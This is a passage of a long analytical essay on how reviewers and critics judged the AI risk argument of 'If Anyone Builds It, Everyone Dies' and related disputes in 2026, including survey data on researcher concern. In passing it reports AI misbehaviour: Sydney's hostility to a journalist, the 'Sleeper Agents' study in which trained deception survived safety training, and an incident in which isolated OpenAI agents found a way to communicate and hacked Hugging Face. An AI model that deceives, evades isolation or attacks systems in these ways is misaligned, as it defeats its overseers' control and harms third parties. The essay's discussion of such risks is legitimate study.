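Kelsey Piper took the opposite approach to Watkins. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, she wrote that reviewers like to reflect on an author or a cultural moment, but that "the only question that matters" about a book predicting everyone's death is whether it is correct.

Collier wrote the strongest review of this kind. She edits *Asterisk*, a magazine with many readers who work on AI risk, and is worried about superintelligence herself. She did not criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's qualifications, and said that she herself wasn't the most qualified person to judge the book.

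Her main objection was that the authors' certainty of disaster depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, which Yudkowsky calls foom. If progress is gradual, as Brooks expected in 2017, engineers can learn from their mistakes on weaker systems, and humanity will have more than one attempt. She complained that the book mentions this jump in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it.

Collier also argued that Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion whatever the evidence. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and thought its values would change drastically as it rewrote itself. The 2025 book argues that an AI's values will be alien because nobody writes them by hand. If he would have predicted alien values either way, the fact that engineers now train their systems is little reason to believe the prediction. As a smaller example, Collier pointed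 out that the book cites "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, but doesn't mention that developers had since made such open hostility very rare.

Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, defended the book at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and Mowshowitz made several of the same points in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both argued that progress can be continuous and still too fast for anyone to use what they learn, and that competition between several powerful AIs would leave developers less time for safety. They also noted that Yudkowsky and Soares accept that studying current systems is informative, but don't think it will be informative enough. Jeffrey Ladish also defended the book, but conceded that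 Yudkowsky had been wrong to expect AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein almost at once. AI has instead spent years in between, and Ladish thought systems at that intermediate level might help with safety research.

These replies keep the argument plausible, but they don't justify the authors' confidence in it. If AI capabilities don't jump suddenly, the argument depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to the first one that could take control, and nobody knows that yet. An argument with such an uncertain step can support a serious risk of extinction, but not the 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave Roose.

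Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, restated this point in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, with his own estimates towards the lower end. He favours doing many things at once, including measures to slow AI down at the critical stage. He asked how anyone could be sure that all such work would fail, even with help from AI systems of roughly human ability and extra time gained by controlling or bargaining with them.

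One commenter asked instead why anyone should be sure that the work would succeed, and wanted the risk reduced to about 0.1%. Even MacAskill's lowest figure is far above that, so the two disagree about how much risk is acceptable as well as how much there is.

Bensinger, who was defending the book, had also misread MacAskill by relying on his reputation instead of his text. He took MacAskill to be fairly relaxed about AI, although MacAskill had written in his review that the risk of misaligned AI takeover was "enormously important". When Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, challenged him, Bensinger explained that he still associated MacAskill with his earlier, more optimistic views and had read the sentence in that light. He admitted that he had been overconfident, though he thought the review had invited the mistake.

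Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he agreed that AI might go rogue, that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should be more concerned. He rejected what he understood to be two of the book's premises: that any AI smarter than humans would inevitably try to eliminate them, and that nothing could then stop it. He also thought the book's fictional AI takeover relied on too many unlikely events.

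His last objection is sound if the AI needs every step of one plan to work. Five steps with a 50% chance each would all succeed only about 3% of the time. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story tries many plans and expects some to fail. If it tried five independent plans, each with a 20% chance, at least one would succeed about 67% of the time. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence favors the AI, because people who discovered one plan would probably start looking for the others.

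*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the more basic complaint that the book offers parables and vague theory where readers would expect evidence. Parables can make an argument easier to follow without making its conclusion more likely to be true.

The table compares eight reviews, all from established outlets or recognised specialists. The selection deliberately includes both friendly and hostile responses, so the proportion of each may not be typical.

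| Reviewer | On the authors' education or expertise | On the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Watkins, *New Statesman* | Mentions that Yudkowsky left school, without drawing a conclusion from it | Leaves it open |
| Ball, *Spectator* | Uses their lack of expertise against their policies | Answers it in part |
| Shariatmadari, *Guardian* | Cites a failed forecast, but doesn't dismiss Yudkowsky for it | Takes it seriously |
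| Marche, *New York Times* | Likens the book to Scientology | Wrongly says key terms are undefined |
| Jacob Aron, *New Scientist* | Not the basis of his objection | Disputes what it means for an AI to want something |
| Marcus, *Times Literary Supplement* | Not the basis of his objection | Disputes two premises |
| Collier, *Asterisk* | Not raised | Attacks it in detail |
| MacAskill, online | Not the basis of his objection | Disputes the level of confidence |

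Collier and MacAskill both belong to the AI risk community, where many respected figures lack machine learning degrees. They had little to gain from challenging Yudkowsky and Soares's credentials, because the same challenge would have applied to them. They also knew the pair's earlier work well enough to notice what the book had left out.

### Endorsements as borrowed credentials

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that Yudkowsky's institute had few impressive endorsements. The 2025 book has plenty, and Mowshowitz reproduces eleven from its website. An endorsement gives credibility to authors who lack credentials, but how much depends on what the endorser knows about the subject and what the endorsement says.

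Only two of the eleven are AI researchers. Bengio wrote that exploring such possibilities "helps surface critical risks and questions", and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the book essential reading. Neither said the authors were right. The two who came closest work in other fields. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, found it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe people out. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, praised the authors for showing how to prevent superhuman AI "from killing us all".

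Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was more careful. He doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but thinks the authors' proposals for global safeguards deserve serious consideration. His experience is most relevant to policy, where Ball thought the authors lacked expertise. However, Shanahan didn't endorse the proposals or mention military strikes.

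Other endorsers brought more fame than expertise. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Nobel laureate in economics, called the book clear and compelling. The actor and writer Stephen Fry said it was the most important he had read for years. Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2023 statement without believing that AI would cause extinction, praised the book's treatment of AI's "very real risks". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, wrote that the book explains why the current path is extremely dangerous. But he has also said that he disagrees quite strongly with Yudkowsky, for reasons that are "subtle and not obvious".

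Many people recommend the book without accepting its thesis. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris called its first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but he wasn't persuaded that superintelligence would kill everyone. Publishers also choose which comments to print, so readers don't see replies from people who declined to praise the book. The endorsements are decent evidence that informed people think the danger deserves attention, but weak evidence for the claim in the title that extinction is nearly certain.

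### Guilt by association

Some reviewers judged the authors by who admires them, funds them or belongs to their circle, rather than by what they know.

Watkins did this most openly. He noted that the investor Peter Thiel had funded MIRI early on and that Sam Altman had suggested Yudkowsky deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and concluded that "the worst people in the world already admire this guy". But both men disagree with the book. Watkins himself quoted Thiel as saying that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist", and Altman runs one of the companies that Yudkowsky wants to stop. Their admiration might be a sign of Yudkowsky's influence, but it can't count against a conclusion that they reject.

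Ball mentioned two more notorious admirers of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel: Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm behind Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency business, and the activist known as Ziz, whose followers face accusations over several killings. Ball offered them as examples of how far Yudkowsky's influence reaches, which is reasonable, but a reader may take them as a reason to distrust Yudkowsky. He didn't choose these admirers, and the association would matter more if the argument for AI risk had led them to do what they did, which Ball didn't claim.

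Arc magazine reports a more relevant criticism from Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology. Torres notes that Yudkowsky and Soares think people might one day re-engineer themselves, and that their more intelligent descendants might then build a safe superintelligence, which both men would welcome. The book plays this down. The criticism concerns Yudkowsky and Soares's own beliefs rather than their friends', and readers considering joining their campaign may well want to know about those beliefs. The beliefs have no bearing on whether superintelligence built with current methods would be safe.

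Critics also questioned motives, as they had in 2023. According to Religion News Service, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accept that some people who sign warnings about AI are sincere, but think others exaggerate its power to attract investment or research funding. Adam Becker made a similar point in his *Atlantic* review of the book, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Karpf admiringly called the review "scathing" in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. The point about investment doesn't fit authors who want to ban the product. The suspicion about research funding is fairer, since MIRI depends on donations.

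### Does the argument need a conscious machine?

An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet combined guilt by association with a real objection. Its writer couldn't forget, while reading the book, that it came from "the same community of nerds that brought us Roko's Basilisk". That thought experiment, which a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010, imagines a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post. The idea also has little in common with the book, because the basilisk singles people out for what they did, while the book's superintelligence is indifferent to them.

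The main objection in The Hinternet's review is about consciousness. The reviewer accuses people excited about AI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, of something close to a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim is that AI systems will develop malign intentions, which only a being with a mind can do. The safer one is that it doesn't matter whether they have intentions at all. The reviewer grants that Yudkowsky has never promoted the idea that machines are about to become conscious, but thinks much of the book makes sense only if they do.

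The authors had addressed this question by asking whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win. They answered, "That's between you and your dictionary," meaning that Stockfish will beat nearly everyone whichever word people use. The Hinternet's writer finds this evasive, because whether an AI is conscious and really wants things should affect what we predict it will do. Aron's objection in *New Scientist* was also about wanting, and Mowshowitz replied that the book answers it in detail.

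When Marcus pointed out that existing AI systems show no malice, Mowshowitz replied, as advocates usually do, that indifference is enough. An AI that was very good at rearranging the world to suit some goal could be dangerous without feeling anything. A heat-seeking missile isn't conscious, but a pilot will make better decisions if he expects it to follow him.

This answers the charge that the argument depends on consciousness. To revive that charge, a critic would have to name something a conscious system would do that an equally capable unconscious one would not. But the Stockfish example proves less than the authors suggest. Stockfish's programmers built it to win at chess, and all it can do is choose moves, so anyone can predict what it will aim for. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people and may not pursue any single aim from one situation to the next. The authors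 therefore need to show that training will produce systems with stable goals that extend well beyond the task at hand. Companies are trying to build AI that carries out long plans on its own, which makes such goals more likely, but how stable they would be is an empirical question.

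## The disputes over who may speak in autumn 2026

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had ever trained a leading AI system, but in early September 2026 a similar warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at two companies that train them, first OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%.

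Coxon's announcement attracted far more attention than most warnings had. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, said that "the Coxon moment" reached the floor of Congress within weeks. Others then began asking why anyone should listen to him.

### What a junior researcher can know

An essayist in Prospect found it odd that the resignation of "a junior researcher" had set off such a debate and wrote that Coxon and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers" in the effort to build very powerful AI.

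Coxon's rank matters more for some of his claims than for others. He had worked at both companies, so he was well placed to report how carefully they behaved and what his colleagues believed, although he may have generalised from the colleagues he knew best. The journalist Jesse Singal reports in *Will AI Kill You?* that Coxon also predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything". His job helped him make that forecast only by showing him how fast the systems were improving. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, just as refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause in 2024 was good evidence that Kokotajlo was, but sincere people can still misjudge probabilities.

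"Foot soldier" is a poor description of Hubinger, who was the lead author of "Sleeper Agents" (2024). In that experiment, researchers trained language models to behave deceptively and found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Other specialists can read and criticise that work in a way they can't with his figure of 10%, which is a personal judgement.

### Builders who supposedly know best

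Prospect's essayist conceded that nobody could call Hinton a foot soldier, and Hinton had just told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The essayist mainly complained that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from because they assumed the people making the technology must "know best".

There are decent reasons to doubt that assumption. Some of the field's founders expected machines to have human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades of 1956 and regarded chess as a good test of intelligence. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but it used calculation that was clearly not general thought. The essayist also argued that AI researchers have long held a view of the human mind that conflicts with the views of people who study it. For example, Hinton suspects that today's systems are conscious, but very few cognitive scientists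 agree.

This is a charge of epistemic trespassing, made against AI researchers instead of philosophers. It is fair when a computer scientist makes confident claims about consciousness, but Hinton could be wrong about consciousness and right about the risk. The history of failed predictions is more relevant, because it shows that builders can be too optimistic about their own field. However, experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress.

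The linguist Emily Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She told Prospect that "many different kinds of expertise" were needed to counter the growing power of technology companies. According to the essay, she complained that people in the industry are readily believed whether they promote AI or fear it, while the media ignore its critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender was therefore asking for a platform for other people, not asking readers to disbelieve Coxon. A newspaper could meet her request by interviewing a labour economist and a linguist as well as an engineer.

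In 2017 Brooks complained that people who feared AI didn't work in the field. In autumn 2026 critics objected that AI workers were getting too much credit for their experience. The two objections are compatible if practical experience is necessary but not sufficient, and Brooks and Bender are different people who may simply disagree. A critic would be inconsistent only if he held a lack of experience against Yudkowsky but gave Coxon no credit for having it.

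Some of the new objections go further and treat industry experience as a reason for distrust. The Prospect essayist argued that technology companies had promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people cannot understand, and that the companies now seemed to believe it themselves. On this view, a warning that AI could kill everyone flatters the people who build it. Vanity may motivate some executives, but it is a strange motive to attribute to someone who has just resigned and accused two employers of recklessness. A warning motivated by vanity can also still be correct.

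The essayist wrote that the real counter-argument was about framing rather than "numbers or probabilities". Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, argued more concretely that regulation designed around "a future fantasy" would distract governments from the hard work of governing present technology. But calling the danger a fantasy assumes that its probability is close to zero. If Hubinger's figure were even roughly right, few people would consider extinction a distraction. Critics can reject the figure, and they have good grounds to ask how he arrived at it, but they can't avoid asking what the right figure is.

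### Do insiders have better evidence?

Coxon's defenders usually reply that insiders have evidence outsiders lack. Insiders use models before release and hear about failures that their employers don't announce. This argument was plausible in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. When METR investigated, OpenAI restricted the group's access, so even the outside specialists whom the company had let in saw only part of the evidence.

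LeCun and Brooks had both expected engineers to notice dangerous behaviour in time to correct it. But in this incident, according to Singal, OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face reported it. This strengthens the case for worrying about AI, but it also makes it less safe to assume that the people closest to a system understand it best.

The computer scientist Cal Newport disputed the reply more directly in a *New York Times* column that Singal describes. Newport argued that leading AI figures' talk of catastrophe doesn't mean they have seen evidence the public hasn't. He thought their language was "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I." The rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and many people who work on AI safety come from it.

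Singal classes Newport's argument as "the Weirdo Argument", meaning one that discounts claims about AI because the people who make them are odd. He admits that many of them are. The community is heavily male, with some polyamory and sex parties, and he discloses that he knows some of its members and gives money to effective altruist causes. He is right that none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. But Newport's argument, at least in the passage Singal quotes, is better than the label suggests. It is Goldman's point about the guru and his followers, that agreement adds little evidence if people would have agreed whatever the facts were.

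Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that the danger is serious. An employee from a community where 90% would raise the alarm if the danger were serious, and 80% would do so if it weren't, raises the alarm. The reader should move only to about 11%:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If the alarm comes from someone with no such background, and the two figures are 50% and 10%, the reader should revise their estimate to about 36%.

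Newport's argument is therefore strongest against employees who were already worried when they joined. It has some force against Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI before Anthropic, but little against Hinton, who came to his view late and by a different route. It also doesn't apply to records of what AI agents did, since those don't depend on the reader's beliefs. This suggests that insiders would be more persuasive if they described incidents. But in the posts that Singal and Prospect quote, Coxon mostly gives his conclusions. Other employees of AI companies had already voiced concern in an open letter in July.

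Singal also complains that Newport contrasted the rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI. Huang's enormous financial interest in preventing a panic is a good reason not to treat him as a neutral judge, but it has no bearing on Newport's point about the rationalists.

### Alexander's challenge to Pinker

The second dispute that autumn was between two people who don't build AI. On 20 September, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on whether AI threatened human survival. Alexander, a psychiatrist, had published a list of AI researchers worried about the risk in 2015 and had since co-written "AI 2027". He has put the chance of AI causing human extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker, the Harvard psychologist whom Musk attacked in 2018, had argued against such fears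 for years.

They had already disagreed in 2022, in email exchanges about whether larger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Scott Aaronson, who also took part, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Alexander were struck by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and several others paid more attention to its blunders.

According to Shapira's programme notes, Alexander's challenge included a stake of $5,000 against $1,000. He wrote that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back.

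Pinker (2026) declined the debate six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published by Quillette. He said he was choosing to "delope", which means to deliberately fire into the ground in a duel. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated subject to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He also asked why two people who valued bets would bet on an audience's reaction instead of a prediction they could check.

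His case was good, since the Munk Debate of 2023 had hardly moved its audience and had settled nothing about AI. Alexander conceded this in a reply on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, but said he had never proposed a debate as a way to find the truth. He said he had proposed it because duelling was illegal in California and he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

### What they said about each other

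Alexander had made the accusation in more detail in a second post on 20 September, which Pinker quotes. He alleged that Pinker had said, or had "boosted" other people saying, that the worriers were afraid of AI only because they were male, that nobody could trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles", that they were paranoid, and that they should be laughed out of the room.

Most of these are personal attacks. A man's sex and living arrangements are even less relevant to his argument than his degree, which at least indicates that he has studied something. But writing such a remark is worse than reposting an article that contains one, and Alexander's list doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone who shares a long article may agree with its main argument but not its jokes. He still helps spread the jokes, and a writer as famous as Pinker spreads them to many readers.

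Pinker answered that he had never criticised Alexander or publicly disagreed with him, "let alone called you names". He apologised for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios were preposterous. He said Alexander was taking criticism of an idea personally, and that as rationalists they should both accept that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

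The principle is sound, but Pinker denied a narrower charge than the one Alexander made. Alexander had complained about the treatment of "us", and Pinker replied that he had never insulted "you". Both could be telling the truth if the insults were aimed at a group and not at Alexander personally.

Pinker had criticised the group in a 2023 email exchange about AI risk with the writer Richard Hanania, who published it. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker complained that the discussions had lost touch with "real AI" and with other relevant subjects, including evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology and the history of technology. He accused the group of sharing a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He thought they began with a few assumptions and added one doubtful step after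 another until their conclusions were no longer plausible. He called this an occupational hazard of belonging to a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower".

The first part of this is one of the better credential challenges, because Pinker named the knowledge he thought was missing, as Ballantyne would require, and didn't mention degrees. A biologist or a sociologist could use his list to look for specific errors, though the challenge would have been stronger if he had named one. The charge about "real AI" also fits poorly with Hinton and Bengio, who joined the warning that year.

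His complaint about long chains of reasoning is a general version of the objection Marcus later made to Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional takeover, and it can be answered the same way. The remark about brainpower is about the people themselves and offers a reason why they went wrong, which is useful only once somebody has shown that they did.

Alexander had once recommended a cooler approach to readers who had lost respect for Pinker because of his views on AI. In a passage included in *Steven Pinker*, Stafforini's page of quotations, he told them that respect was beside the point. Pinker was "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments", and readers should evaluate what came out. By that rule, Pinker's honour has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Alexander could reply that the rule is for people who check arguments, and that many of Pinker's readers trust him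 without checking. If so, it matters how Pinker uses their trust, but a complaint about his conduct still doesn't affect the strength of his arguments.

### Pinker's predictions

In his reply to the open letter, Alexander said he would address the arguments before "directly impugning your honor". He began with Pinker's claim that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to machines. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems, bad at others, and able to learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

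Alexander replied that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties with the word. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. He also cited a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines could never be larger than people. Size has no single meaning, because a snake is long but not tall, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

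Alexander then turned to Pinker's record. In 2022 people were discussing GPT-3's failure to work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. By Alexander's account, he predicted that later models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI still couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Later models solve problems of this kind easily.

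Alexander chose these examples himself, as Garfinkel chose Yudkowsky's failures in 2022, so they don't show how accurate Pinker usually is. But they all concern the question under discussion, and Pinker has accepted the general point. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site summarising a report in The Decoder, he admitted in his open letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering and independent oversight against them.

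The record should make readers doubt Pinker the next time he says that AI is about to reach a limit. It is much weaker evidence on whether a more capable system would turn on people. The comparison between GPT versions also does not refute the second half of his argument, because a system might improve at every test and still have to wait months for the result of an experiment. Judging how much this would slow down a dangerous AI requires the knowledge of people who run experiments as much as that of people who train models.

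Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Alexander had written that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words aloud on a stage and asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used "Really? Really?" as a heading above a passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It is fair to hold Alexander to a scenario he helped write, but incredulity is not an argument against it, just as it would not have been one against Pinker. Every detailed story about the future will contain some details that look silly.

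Pinker also blurred the dates. Right after giving Alexander's odds of extinction, he remarked that 2027, the authors' "modal (most likely) year", was about six weeks away. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, but the killing happens in mid-2030, according to the passage he had just quoted. Pinker did mention that the authors' median forecasts were later.

### One standard for both men

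In these exchanges, neither Pinker nor Alexander told the other to keep quiet because he wasn't an AI researcher. Pinker introduced Alexander as a "psychiatrist and blogger extraordinaire" and drew no conclusion from it. Brooks's old demand for practical experience, if applied evenly, would exclude both men and leave the subject to people like Coxon and Hubinger. A preference for people who study minds, which Prospect's essayist seems to favour, would readmit Pinker and perhaps Alexander. A ban on anyone with a financial interest in AI would exclude Huang and probably Hubinger. Each rule has some merit, but people can choose whichever one supports the conclusion they already want.

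A better test is what each man knows about the particular claim he is making. Pinker has spent his career studying language and the mind, which gives him authority on whether intelligence is one thing or many. He also defends the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a form of computation, so he can't be dismissed as someone who believes machines could never think. Alexander's medical training is less relevant to AI than Pinker's work, but he better judged how language models would develop. Neither has special knowledge of how training affects an AI system's goals.

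People who join the debate also need to know the opposing argument, which doesn't take a credential. In a comment on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a reader who loved Pinker's books was saddened that he had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another commenter quoted his complaint that people imagine an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The advocates' argument doesn't assume such a lust, yet according to ITHome, Pinker still argued in his 2026 open letter that the doom scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. To answer the argument, he would have to explain why a very capable system with a goal wouldn't seek the means to achieve it, or why training wouldn't give it lasting goals. As a psychologist who has written about where human motives come from,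 he could have useful things to say about that.

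## Whether the exchanges damaged the field's credibility

The quarrel between Alexander and Pinker probably changed few minds about AI, but fourteen years of such quarrels may have made people less willing to listen to anyone who works on existential risk. Showing that credential challenges had this effect would require evidence that trust in the field fell, or rose less than it otherwise would have, and that the challenges were the reason. There is a fair amount of evidence about how much danger AI researchers and the public see in AI, less about whom governments consult, and almost none about the reasons for either.

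### How worried AI researchers are

Credential challenges should matter most to machine learning researchers, who can best tell whether an advocate lacks technical knowledge. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included around 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

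Of those who answered, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The 78% is good evidence that the subject has become respectable among these researchers, but it doesn't show that they accept the advocates' conclusions.

Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on this idea, so most of these experts could not judge that case on its merits.

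Advocates can conclude that experts dismissed ideas they had never encountered. Field leans toward this conclusion because the people who knew less about AI safety were also less worried. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check, agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. Among those who knew the term, 15% agreed. However, people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come first. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks are overstated. The square of that correlation is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only around 5% of the variation in answers.

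Critics can conclude instead that the advocates failed to publish where experts read. Bostrom set out instrumental convergence in a philosophy journal and a popular book, and Yudkowsky wrote mostly on blogs. Field cites Vael Gates, who conducted around 100 interviews in 2022 and found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by and for people like themselves. Both explanations could be true, and they could be connected, since a researcher might skip a blog because its author has no degree. Field didn't ask people why they hadn't read the arguments, so his survey doesn't show how often that happened.

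The closest thing to a test of whether a respected name helps is a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. According to Slate Star Codex, the survey presented researchers with the standard argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in calm language and under Stuart Russell's name. About 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. Only 5% ranked that problem among the most important in the field, and 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems. Researchers evidently could accept the argument from someone they respected, though few found it urgent. But no second group read the same text under Yudkowsky's name, so we don't know how much Russell's reputation helped.

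AI Impacts conducted the fourth edition of this survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each edition asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and how likely an outcome as bad as human extinction was.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of such machines | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome |
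|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the most useful for judging the effect of credentials. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes in full the 2023 survey, which ran that October. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement on extinction. Researchers brought their forecast for human-level machines forward by 13 years but left their median estimate of the risk at 5%. If many had been discounting the danger only because the best-known people warning of it lacked credentials, the two scientists' support should probably have raised that estimate.

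The median's rise to 10% a year later is also smaller than it looks. The average answer to the main question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents in the latest survey gave at least a 10% chance, but between 38% and 51% had done so in 2023, depending on the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change.

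Other answers changed more. In 2016, 47% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and by the latest survey 72% wanted more of it. Yet respondents split almost evenly on whether AI should develop faster, slower or at its present pace. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though someone can think a 10% chance of catastrophe is realistic and still worry more about something else.

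Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey answered, and the survey probably reached too few employees of the leading companies, which now publish less. It also predates "AI 2027", Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the incidents of 2026. A more recent but much smaller survey by the news site Cybernews questioned 103 published researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% had preferred a slower pace, so the events of 2026 may not have changed researchers' views much.

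Leading researchers have nevertheless taken up one of Yudkowsky's oldest themes, whether or not they got it from him. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at AI companies.

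None of these surveys suggests that researchers became less worried while critics were challenging the advocates' credentials. But no survey measured what researchers thought of the advocates, and a researcher might put the risk at 10% and still find Yudkowsky's television appearances embarrassing.

### Whom the public believes

The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to hear the same warning from different speakers. No such experiment appears to have compared a self-taught advocate with a qualified scientist, so nobody knows how large the effect on the public is. A few studies have examined related questions.

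*Paper Summary* reports on 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions before and after seeing a news item or video about AI risk. One item featured Musk and another featured Hawking. The share of people who became more aware of the risk ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item. The items differed in content as well as speaker, so the gap can't be attributed to fame or expertise.

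*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard study, covers 89 people who heard Soares, one of the challenged advocates, speak at the university. Their median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates, while people who already knew it well did not. Soares evidently doesn't need a doctorate to persuade a university audience. However, these listeners had chosen to come, and their initial median was ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. The study had no comparison group, Soares was one of its authors, and it couldn't include anyone who stayed away because of what they had heard about him.

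Better credentials might not help much with the general public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The main reason was fear that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. The distrust therefore comes partly from a belief the advocates share, and a professor of AI who warns about AI might be distrusted too or might gain credit for candour. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reviews the effort to reach the public through authority figures and doubts that this produced the popular movement the paper favours.

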